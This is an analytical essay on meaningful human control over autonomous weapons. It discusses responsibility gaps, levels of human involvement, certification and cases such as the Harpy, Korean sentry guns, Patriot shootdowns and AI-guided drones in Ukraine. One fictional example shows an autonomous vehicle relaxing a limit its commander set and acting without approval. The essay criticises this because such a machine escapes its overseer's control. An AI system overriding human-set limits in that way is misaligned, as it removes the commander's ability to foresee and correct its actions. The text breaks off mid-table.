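According to W3, a competent user can foresee the results. This is easier to accept for a gun that fires at anything above a certain speed than for a drone with a learned classifier. In a 2023 chapter on meaningful human command, Devitt describes a ground vehicle whose software identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That figure may be reliable in normal light and familiar surroundings, but the object may be a cardboard cut-out that the enemy made to fool the sensor, or the software may mistake every vehicle in the fog for a truck. The figure measures how well the image fits what the program has learned, so a commander can't simply treat it as the probability that there is a truck.

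In response, Wood recommends combining several sensors so that one can correct another. He also compares unpredictable software to a fragmentation grenade, which a soldier controls even though nobody knows where each fragment will go. He says that if a weapon is so unpredictable that its user can't limit its effects, the user has probably violated the duty of distinction but hasn't lost control.

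Adding sensors helps most when their errors differ. If two sensors each misidentify 10% of bulldozers as tanks, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of bulldozers. But in Wood's example, radar, sound and vibration all fail to separate tanks from bulldozers, because both machines are large, loud and heavy. A fourth sensor that responds to size, noise or weight would add little, while a camera might help because it detects something different.

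The comparison with a grenade works only if someone has measured how often the software errs in the conditions where the army will use it. Engineers can explode many grenades and measure how far the fragments travel. They can also test a classifier on many pictures, but the results may not hold in another country or against an enemy trying to deceive it. The classifier's errors may also cluster, so that the weapon attacks every lorry of one type instead of an occasional lorry at random.

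However, a commander can predict some of what a drone will do even if nobody understands its classifier. A simple timer and a limited supply of fuel restrict where and when it can attack, though the commander can't foresee which objects it will choose. These limits may be enough if the area contains only enemy vehicles, but if it also contains a village, the commander needs reliable evidence about the classifier.

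### The responsibility gap

Wood thinks that people who use an autonomous weapon to extend their will remain the authors of what it does, so they are also responsible for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that sufficiently sophisticated weapons would leave nobody responsible. He imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow rejected each of the candidates for blame in the aircraft's case:

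- The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
- The commander gave it orders, but is no more responsible for its independent choice than for a subordinate's disobedience.
- The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. His argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own, so it hardly applies to a ship's gun.

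Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that even a nearly autonomous weapon would not excuse its commander. They compare such a weapon to a child soldier. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children he armed and sent to fight. Adults who give weapons to someone who is not competent to use them become responsible for the results.

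For simpler machines, Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. Suppose engineers build a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton lorry destroys it, the driver is responsible, and if it falls because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if it falls after heavy rain of a kind expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

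Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities should set a weapon's tolerance level, engineers should build to it, and commanders should stay within the weapon's limits. Suppose the level allowed a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Even if everyone did their job, some civilians would die and nobody would be to blame. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when its product is worth selling but has rare and serious side effects. Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame, although they reject Sparrow's gap in responsibility.

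They then ask when a state may impose such a risk on the other side's civilians, and set two conditions. The weapon must expose those civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The first condition protects them from being sacrificed for other people's benefit. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. Simpson and Müller compare two policies that would reduce this number:

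| | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Policy F | Falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Policy G | Disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in a million for the rest | 10 |

Policy F is objectionable because it puts some people in greater danger to make others safer, whereas policy G, though unequal, makes everyone safer. Weapons that meet the first condition resemble policy G, since they remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce the risk to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller would regulate such weapons rather than ban them, but whether any weapon meets the condition is an empirical question. They think the condition is easiest to meet where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater or in air-to-air combat.

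Burri's answer to the gap is less successful. She argues that a programmer who hides the unpredictability of a weapon's software is responsible for any unforeseeable harm. Arandjelović objects that the programmer knew about the danger, so the harm was not unforeseeable in the relevant sense. The difficult case is when everyone has been honest and careful. Simpson and Müller address it directly, accepting that sometimes nobody is to blame.

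Even a complete answer to Sparrow would not establish W4. A farmer who lets a bull loose in a crowded market is responsible for the injuries partly because he knew he couldn't control it. Similarly, a commander may be responsible for releasing a weapon that was beyond her control. Wood therefore needs his premises about foresight, in addition to her responsibility, to show that she had control.

### Advance directives and human command

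Devitt suggests that commanders exercise control in advance through an **advance control directive**, which would authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can communicate with it. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require the system to keep records for later review.

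Before signing, the commander would work with the system in training and simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast engagement so that she could examine each decision, and speed up a weeks-long mission so that she didn't lose concentration. Devitt holds that a commander can be morally responsible only if she decides freely, knows the relevant facts and is capable of acting on them. If others mislead her about the system to get her signature, the directive doesn't make her responsible.

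This would make W3 more credible, since a captain who had watched her gun handle a hundred simulated ferries would know better what it would do near a real one. But Devitt's medical comparison also reveals a weakness, because she reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for because people can limit their functions, but she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

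Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" for a looser arrangement. They base it on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. A commander would give the machine her intent and some limits, and it would choose its own actions within them. They want designers to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences similar to the ones that guide the commander. They don't try to predict its actions, and say that doing so may be impossible in some circumstances. In their view, the deployment of an autonomous system always follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Like Kasher's similar claim, this doesn't settle whether it would be fair to blame anyone in the chain.

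Their fictional example is an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report to her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends her a message, but the area is a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, because her intent was to save the soldier's life without delay. She receives the message when the vehicle is partway through the detour, and approves the new route.

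For an ambulance, this is probably the right decision. It would be much more worrying in a weapon, because the equivalent of the detour might be an attack outside the area the commander approved. Wood's argument relies on limits that the commander sets before release and that continue to apply when nobody can reach the machine. If the machine may relax a limit whenever it calculates that doing so would serve the commander's purpose, she can no longer use that limit to foresee what it will do.

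## Whether the defence case extends to other weapons

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is an unusually easy case for control before activation. When the frigate's captain selected automatic mode over clear water, six features of the situation made it easier to accept that nobody would approve each shot:

- The target was an object with nobody on board.
- It was already attacking the ship.
- Few civilians were near.
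- The gun could hit things only in a limited area around the ship.
- There were only seconds to respond.
- People were close enough to switch the gun off.

Most other weapons lack at least one of these features, and some lack nearly all of them.

### Removing one feature at a time

Allowing the gun to fire at crewed boats as well probably matters more than any of the other changes. Unlike a missile, a crew can surrender, and the people on board may turn out to be fishermen. A sailor might also want to spare them for a reason that nobody programmed, and Shany and Shereshevsky defend the freedom to do so. Mistakes would also be much worse, because they would kill a crew rather than waste ammunition on a stray drone.

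An empty missile launcher parked in a field is harder to identify than an incoming missile. A weapon can recognise the missile by its speed and course, but it has to recognise the launcher by its appearance, and what looks like a launcher may be a decoy or a wreck. The attacker can usually wait and check, so there is less reason to let the weapon fire without human approval.

The presence of civilians matters less if they are in danger anyway. The main concern is whether firing endangers people who would otherwise be safe. Iron Dome intercepts rockets above towns. Debris may land on people, but the rocket might have too. Globes' *AI on the battlefield* (2020) treats Iron Dome as a relatively simple case, partly because soldiers supervise every battery. It contrasts this with Trophy, the Israeli system that protects tanks, which may endanger infantry nearby. Those soldiers might have been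 safe from the rocket fired at the tank.

A frigate moves, but its officers can watch the area within range of its gun. If a weapon flies to a distant valley to search it, its users may have checked the valley hours earlier or not at all.

Time matters in two ways. A missile leaves the captain only seconds to respond, so she can't approve each shot. That excuses the lack of approval, but it doesn't give her control. The gun may be in automatic mode only briefly, which helps her keep control because her information is still accurate when it fires. The excuse doesn't apply when there are ten minutes to consider each target. If a weapon stays on for a week, its commander's information is soon out of date.

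Finally, suppose the crew abandons the frigate and leaves the gun on. It will defend an empty ship until it runs out of ammunition, and nobody will notice the ferry. The gun still works as well against missiles, but people can no longer correct an earlier decision.

### Three jobs for human control

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, have developed rules that depend on features like these. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), reject any single standard for all weapons. They think it is too permissive to accept control at the planning stage alone, as the Dutch government proposed and as Wood's argument would often allow, because conditions can change after release. But forbidding all autonomy would outlaw systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, whose use against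 shells and missiles has been largely undisputed. They start instead from three jobs that people have to do:

- **Guarding against failure.** A person must keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall will still make different ones. Researchers have found image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a human operator would easily have noticed.
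- **Securing accountability.** Someone's role must be substantial enough for a court to hold that person criminally responsible if the weapon does what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Compensation from the state is no substitute, because it repairs damage without condemning anyone.
- **Keeping a moral agent in the decision.** A person, and not a machine, must make the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people in the conflict, including enemy soldiers.

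To explain when a commander is accountable, they use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's idea of "robust tracking control". A commander has this control over an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur.

The frigate's captain comes close to this. If she selects automatic mode, the gun will normally destroy the missile, and if she leaves the gun off, it won't. But she can be confident of this only if the situation resembles the one she has in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a commander often can't be confident enough on a crowded battlefield. After a disaster, that commander could plausibly say that she had no way of knowing what the weapon would do. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, whereas Amoroso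 and Tamburrini treat this as a reason to demand more control.

Heller would object to the third job. He argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people have programmed, so when such a weapon kills, the people who determined its targets have decided to kill. If he is right, a moral agent is behind every attack, and the requirement excludes no weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini need the human decision to be about something fairly specific, such as these tanks or this salvo, and not whatever the weapon may find. That seems reasonable, but it makes the third job a matter of degree.

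### Five levels of involvement

To say how much a person must do, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, the chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC):

1. A human selects the target and initiates the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a human can veto.
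5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) accepts only the first level without reservation. Sharkey would allow the second if the operator has time to deliberate about the suggestions. He rejects the third because of automation bias, citing an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. He rejects the fourth because a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt. He cites the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, but they fit only partly, because the crew that hit the Tornado seem to have launched the missile themselves.

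A gun in automatic mode is at level 4 or 5 on Sharkey's scale, so by his account it can't be under meaningful human control. According to ICRAC (2018), he told the Geneva experts that a weapon under such control would no longer be an autonomous weapon. That makes his conclusion true by definition, but his evidence about operators doesn't depend on the definition.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also belong to ICRAC, but they think different weapons need different levels of human control. They propose if-then rules that set the required level according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, a human must supervise it and be able to override it (level 4).

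By default, they require level 1 or 2. States could lower the requirement only by agreeing on an exception for particular weapons and uses, so the default would apply to any new weapon they had not discussed. American policy has no such default. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes Directive 3000.09 as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

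Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) sets out the candidates for exceptions, which their 2021 article largely repeats:

- **Level 3** may be enough for a planned attack on a target that people have already identified. The operator has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It may also be enough against people or crewed objects in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because someone can still check whether the enemy is wounded or surrendering.
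- **Level 4** may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome.
- **Level 5** is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human.

Loitering (circling while looking for a target), learned decision-making and operating in a swarm count in favour of level 1 or 2, because they make a weapon less predictable.

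### When they allowed full autonomy

Amoroso and Tamburrini were more permissive in an earlier paper, *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), which allowed level 5 for Iron Dome and similar systems. They first asked whether a weapon threatened anyone's rights or prevented people from meeting their duties to others. If it did, no good consequences could outweigh this. If it didn't, they asked whether the weapon would endanger peace. Iron Dome passed both tests because it shoots at rockets and is unlikely to be destabilising. They still required officers to choose the area of operation with the law of war in mind.

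The second step can exclude a weapon that harms nobody directly. One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that trails submarines carrying nuclear missiles. It might never fire at anyone, but if it made the submarines easy to find, a government could lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An uninhabited target is therefore not enough to make autonomy acceptable.

| Weapon | 2017 | 2019 and 2021 |
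|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome and similar defences | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Vehicle protection in crowded surroundings | At least level 4 | No separate rule |
| Border sentry gun | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Brimstone missile searching an area | Level 4 | Level 1 or 2 by default |
| Harpy drone | Level 4 | Level 1 or 2 by default |

Iron Dome's level changed mostly because Amoroso and Tamburrini changed their definition of level 4. In 2017 they counted a weapon as level 4 only if the operator had a "manageable" time to veto, and they called the veto over Iron Dome "utterly illusory". By 2019 they had dropped that condition, so Iron Dome moved to level 4 even though its operators had no more time than before. Operators normally seem to approve its launches, so it may often work at level 3 anyway.

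The new label fits a ship's gun during the hours between engagements, when an officer can switch it off, but not during the last three seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this in a footnote, saying that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest special rules for these, such as a display that colours incoming objects by their resemblance to known projectiles. Their exception to the ban on level 5 might suit the gun better. A captain who switches it on for one salvo over empty sea has limited the area and time so tightly that the decision to fire is plainly hers. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't apply the exception to such guns, but if it does apply, an off-the-loop weapon can satisfy their model.

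### The Harpy drone

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. It resembles the gun in some ways, because its targets are military equipment and it can identify them by their transmissions. But a newer version, the Harpy NG, can search an area for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. They worry that an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital in that time. The drone has limited ability to tell objects apart, and a radar signal carries little information about who is beside the transmitter.

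If one civilian vehicle arrives every ten hours on average, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one arrives within nine hours is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%, compared with 0.8% for a gun that is on for five minutes. The Harpy's commander may have checked the area just as carefully as the captain did, but her check protects people for only a small part of the mission. She could reduce the risk by shortening the search or keeping the drone over an isolated military site. Either would bring the risk closer to the gun's without any change to the drone's sensors.

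According to the Washington think tank CNAS, the Harpy was the only weapon in use in 2014 that searched a wide area and attacked by itself (*Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, 2014). CNAS found this curious because engineers could have built such weapons decades earlier, and many countries had built automatic protection for vehicles. Armed forces may have seen a moral or practical difference between the two kinds of system, or few of them may have needed a Harpy.

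The evidence is clearer for Brimstone, the British missile that can search for armoured vehicles within an area its operator chooses. The original version worked only this way. The Royal Air Force considered that incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a version that let people select the target with a laser. So one of the missile's main users considered even a brief search by the missile too much autonomy, at least in that war.

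### Sentry guns on the Korean border

South Korean companies have built sentry guns, including Samsung's SGR-A1, for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The SGR-A1 has an infrared camera and a voice identification system, and it can give a warning or fire rubber bullets or other ammunition. Globes reports that it can act completely autonomously, but that an operator can take command. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that South Korea reportedly hasn't activated the autonomous mode, so the SGR-A1 isn't evidence that the capability has been used, only that it exists.

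The gun is as defensive as a weapon can be. It stays in one place, few civilians enter the zone, and soldiers are nearby. However, its targets are people, and someone walking south across the border may be an attacking soldier or a defector who wants to surrender. Ben Haklai, a lawyer at Microsoft, told a conference that the programmers have to choose whether the gun should shoot at everything that moves or first check for raised hands.

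The need for speed, which helps justify the gun's autonomy, also doesn't apply to the sentry. A person on foot takes minutes to cross open ground, so a soldier has time to look at the camera picture and think. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore require human approval for every shot (level 3). Ronald Arkin listed guarding this zone among the missions suited to autonomous robots, but he can't appeal to speed here and would have to rely on his claim that robots make better judgements than frightened soldiers. That claim is weaker when the soldier is watching from a bunker.

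### Interceptors and crewed aircraft

An air-defence system no longer has the first feature on the list when a crewed aircraft enters its range. Under the later version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, a weapon programmed to engage such aircraft needs at least level 3, and level 1 or 2 if civilians may be present. American policy is similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 allowed supervised autonomous defence against sudden or very large attacks, but not if the system selected humans as targets. Senior officials could override the policy.

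The Tornado shootdown, in which the computer labelled an aircraft as a missile, shows a weakness in any rule that sets the required level of human control by the type of target. If the machine identifies the type, such a mistake also lowers the level of control. It would be safer to set the level according to what may be in the area, which in Iraq included many friendly aircraft.

An army might try to solve this by leaving automatic mode on for objects with a ballistic path and requiring human approval to fire at anything that flies like an aircraft. That would probably have helped the Tornado but not the F-18, because the system that hit the F-18 was responding to a false ballistic track. When friendly aircraft are in the air, a target looking uncrewed on a screen isn't enough to justify firing automatically.

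### Drones that lose contact

Radio jamming has made autonomy useful for attack as well as defence. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems and a former drone operator, described the usual method to Business Insider. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* (2026) reports from the interview that an operator chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera. This "target lock" lets the drone continue if it loses the signal through jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, can also lose its satellite link in a steep dive. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop.

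A drone that only finishes such a run is not autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person has selected the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign missiles that lock on to a preselected target to level 1. The operator can't call off the attack in the last seconds of the flight, just as an artillery crew can't recall a shell it has fired. The case is harder when a drone loses sight of its target and has to find it again. If the chosen lorry drives behind a barn and the drone locks on to a different one, it hits something the operator didn't choose. To preserve the operator's control, the software would have to abandon the attack whenever it couldn't confirm that it had found the same lorry.

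UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) quotes an expert describing a more autonomous method, in which the operator guides the drone to an area and the drone then searches for the target itself. He thinks an operator will still be necessary for years, because a navigation error on a long flight could bring the drone to friendly forces or civilians. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, adds that the software compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

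It is hard to establish how often drones have attacked in this way. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) describes what two Ukrainian products, the LITAVR drone and the TFL-1 guidance module, can do, but not what they have done in combat. Ukraine has also said that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, lost their signal and continued along planned routes with AI, and that their warheads then armed automatically when they detected their targets. Both claims come from a government describing its own success. The record for earlier drones is even less clear. Heller says that both sides have used drones with a fully autonomous mode, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, but concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether anyone has used that mode, since a human normally supervises them.

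The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone near the station and that it had then selected its own target, most likely some propane tanks. In wreckage from this and other strikes in the region, they found small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable.

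The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end. The code can show what the drone could recognise, but it can't by itself establish which target the drone selected that day, and the words "most likely" reflect that uncertainty. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Still, wreckage is much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, and the strike was probably an attack at level 5.

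If the investigators are right about the tanks, the drone attacked an object, as an interceptor does, and three people died because they were nearby. Whoever sent a drone trained to recognise propane tanks to a petrol station had a fairly good idea of what it would hit, so on Wood's account this person may have had control and used it for an unlawful attack.

| Feature | Frigate's gun, open sea | Harpy | Korean sentry gun | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Zaporizhzhia drone |
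|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board the target | Yes | Not always | No | No | Yes |
| Target already attacking | Yes | Not always | Not always | No | No |
| Few civilians or friendly forces near | Yes | May change | Usually | No | No |
| Limited area | Yes | Often large | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Only seconds to respond | Yes | No | No | No, about a minute | No |
| People able to switch it off or call it back | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

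### What "defensive" leaves out

The sentry gun and the Patriot battery were both defensive, but neither has enough in common with the frigate's gun for the same justification to apply. "Defensive" describes a user's purpose, and the same machine can serve several purposes. An army could move a sentry gun from an empty border to a street in an occupied town, where it would still be guarding something. Or it could draw a "defensive zone" five kilometres wide around a headquarters in the middle of a city and release drones to attack any armed person who entered. Every attack would protect the headquarters, but the drones would be hunting people among civilians.

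Amoroso and Tamburrini seem to have noticed the problem. In 2019 they reserved level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", but in 2021 they narrowed this to "exclusively anti-materiel defensive functions", meaning defence against objects. They had warned in 2017 that a commander who has an autonomous weapon for use against objects may feel compelled by military necessity to use it against people.

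It would be better to decide by the features and ignore the label. When a ferry approaches, a captain would then have to ask whether her gun still meets the conditions, even though the gun's purpose hasn't changed. The disadvantage is that features can change within minutes, while a label is easy to apply and check. Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default helps because anyone unsure whether the conditions hold must keep the higher level of control.

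Judging by features can also favour a weapon that is clearly not defensive. Suppose a drone may attack only parked bombers on a remote airfield, for ten minutes, after its commander has checked that no one is near them. This drone has more in common with the frigate's gun than the sentry does, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow it level 4. They could reply that bombing an airfield may start or widen a war, while shooting down a missile only responds to an attack that someone else has begun. That is a serious reason to restrict such drones, but it has little to do with whether the commander controls what they hit.

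## Criteria that would settle the question

Suppose two people study the log of the frigate's first engagement, at 21:20, and agree on every fact. One says the captain controlled the gun, because she had checked her surroundings before selecting automatic mode. The other says nobody controlled it, because nobody could have stopped it. More tests of the gun wouldn't resolve this, because the two disagree about whether people have to exercise control during an attack, and that depends on how they define control.

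There can still be good reasons for choosing one definition over the other. Someone who values a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy has a reason to require control during the attack, at least when an enemy's life is at stake. Someone who mainly wants weapons to hit only what their users intended can accept control before activation, but then needs evidence that the weapon will stay within the limits set in advance, because those limits give no control if it doesn't. Whether a particular weapon does what its users decided, in a particular place, is a factual question that people can test.

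### What to test

A weapon should meet six criteria before its users claim to control it without being able to stop each attack:

1. Its target profile, area and duration have limits, which someone has written down before activation. Testers can send objects just inside and just outside each limit and see which ones the weapon attacks. They should repeat this while jamming its radio and satellite navigation, because a drone that doesn't know where it is can't stay inside a boundary.
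2. Its users know its error rates in the conditions where they will use it. They need to know how often it takes a harmless object for a target, and also how often it misses a real one.
3. Its users can predict what it will do. Examiners can describe situations to the crew, ask them to write down how the weapon will respond, and then run the same situations in a simulator. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 would have failed such a test.
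4. Its rules have not changed since the tests. Engineers can compare a digital fingerprint of the software and its settings, a short code that changes if anything in them changes, with the fingerprint of the version they tested.
5. Its users can stop it, or there is a good reason why they don't need to. Testers can measure the time between the first sign of a mistake and the moment the weapon stops firing. Mary Cummings, in Technology and Society, puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone who is paying perfect attention. Working out that there is a problem takes longer.
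6. A named person answers for the limits. An inspector can look for a signature, but should also ask whether this person knew the error rates and had the authority to refuse.

Anyone who accepts premise (2), that control requires a human able to intervene in each attack, would delete the second half of the criterion about stopping the weapon. A gun that fires faster than people can react would then fail that criterion. So the list doesn't settle the dispute about definitions, but it specifies what someone who agrees with Wood would have to show about a given weapon.

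Proving a low error rate takes many trials. If a weapon has a chance p of mistaking any one harmless object for a target, and the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a mistake before they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a rate of 1 in a million, they would need about three million. A navy could run many of these trials on recorded radar tracks of civil flights. A drone with a learned classifier is harder to test this way, because 3,000 pictures of the same lorry in the same light are not independent trials.

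### The same gun in two places

The number of mistakes also depends on how many harmless objects the weapon meets:

expected wrongful attacks = civilian objects entering per hour × hours active × chance of a false match

Here a wrongful attack is one in which the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target. In an invented example, a ship's gun stays in automatic mode for ten hours, either under airspace closed to civil flights or under a civil air corridor.

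| | Closed airspace | Civil air corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian aircraft entering per hour | 0.01 | 20 |
| Hours active | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a false match | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected wrongful attacks | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

The navy should expect one wrongful attack in every 10,000 such periods in closed airspace and one in every five under the corridor, even though the gun and its error rate are the same.

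The crew could make the corridor as safe as the closed airspace by leaving the gun on for 18 seconds instead of ten hours. Or engineers could reduce the chance of a false match to 1 in 2 million, which would take about six million trials without a false match to demonstrate. Even a much better gun, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, would be expected to make 20 times as many wrongful attacks under the corridor as the ordinary gun would in closed airspace. So a captain can't tell from an accuracy figure alone whether it is safe to switch the gun on.

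The error rate may also differ between the two places. An aircraft that strays into closed airspace may be lost or damaged, or its transponder may have failed, and any of these could make it look more like a threat. If the chance of a false match there were 1 in 10, the expected number would rise a hundredfold, to 0.01. This is still far below the figure for the corridor, but a navy that had measured the gun's errors only on ordinary airliners would have badly underestimated the risk in closed airspace.

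An average error rate can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose the gun always mistakes one type of aircraft for a missile, and this type makes up one flight in a thousand. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the same as if the gun misidentified one flight in a thousand at random. But a navy that finds the fault can switch the gun off when such a flight is due, whereas it can't plan around random errors. This is a reason to ask which aircraft the gun misidentifies as well as how often it does so.

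Supervision is another factor in the formula. If an operator would stop nine out of ten wrongful attacks under the corridor, the expected number falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the gun fires too fast for anyone to stop it, the number stays at 0.2. This treats the operator as a safety device whose value depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Someone who thinks a person must be part of every decision to use force will reject that, however low the error rate.

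The formula also can't determine how many wrongful attacks are too many. An airliner may carry 150 people, so 0.2 expected attacks could mean 30 expected deaths. A navy would have to weigh those deaths against the sailors who might die if the gun were off, or if stricter settings let a missile through. Someone has to make that moral judgement before anyone can say that a weapon has passed.

### Certification in place of supervision

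Cummings would certify weapons instead of having people supervise each attack. She begins with two disasters in which people chose the targets. In 1994 American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the shootdown. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. She argues that requiring human control often means putting people under time pressure and stress, flooding them with information, and then relying on their judgement.

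Cummings's alternative, "meaningful human certification", has two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed force have to prove that the weapon can perform its task. For moving or unexpected targets, it must be significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to events and following the rules of engagement. It also needs protection against hacking. Cummings wants international standards for these tests and wants the United States to stop indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents. She thinks there would be an obligation to use a weapon that passed.

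By her account, a Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building already passes, but a weapon that uses machine learning to find and attack moving targets does not. In 2019 she didn't expect such a weapon to pass in the near future.

Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory", but her proposal keeps much of it. She says the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She adds a requirement for proof, whereas Wood relies mostly on the user's competence and good faith.

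One difficulty with certification, which Cummings herself raises, is that engineers don't know how to test this kind of software for errors in conditions it has never encountered. Until someone solves this, her proposal amounts to a temporary ban on the weapons that worry campaigners most.

"Better than humans" is also too weak a standard in some places. Suppose sailors would mistake one airliner in 500 for a missile and the gun would mistake one in 1,000. The gun would make half as many mistakes, but in the hypothetical air corridor it would still attack a civil aircraft in about one of every five ten-hour periods. A certificate therefore needs an upper limit on expected harm as well as a comparison with people.

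The embassy bombing shows that certifying the weapon is not enough and that someone also has to check the choice of target independently. An accurate missile would still have destroyed the embassy, because people had picked the wrong building. Cummings replies that accountability for such mistakes is "quite clear", but accountability afterwards doesn't prevent them.

It is also unclear whether armed forces would do the work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously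 monitor their project after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

The sample is small and includes tools that are not weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters, because a certificate describes a weapon under test conditions, and without monitoring, nobody will notice when the conditions change.

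Even perfect certification wouldn't satisfy Article 36, which wants a person to judge each attack.

### What the Pentagon requires

American policy already includes a form of certification. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers most of the six criteria but gives no figures for any of them:

| Criterion | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
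|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area and time | Engagements stay within an area and time that fit the commander's intentions, or the weapon stops or asks an operator | How large the area or how long the time may be |
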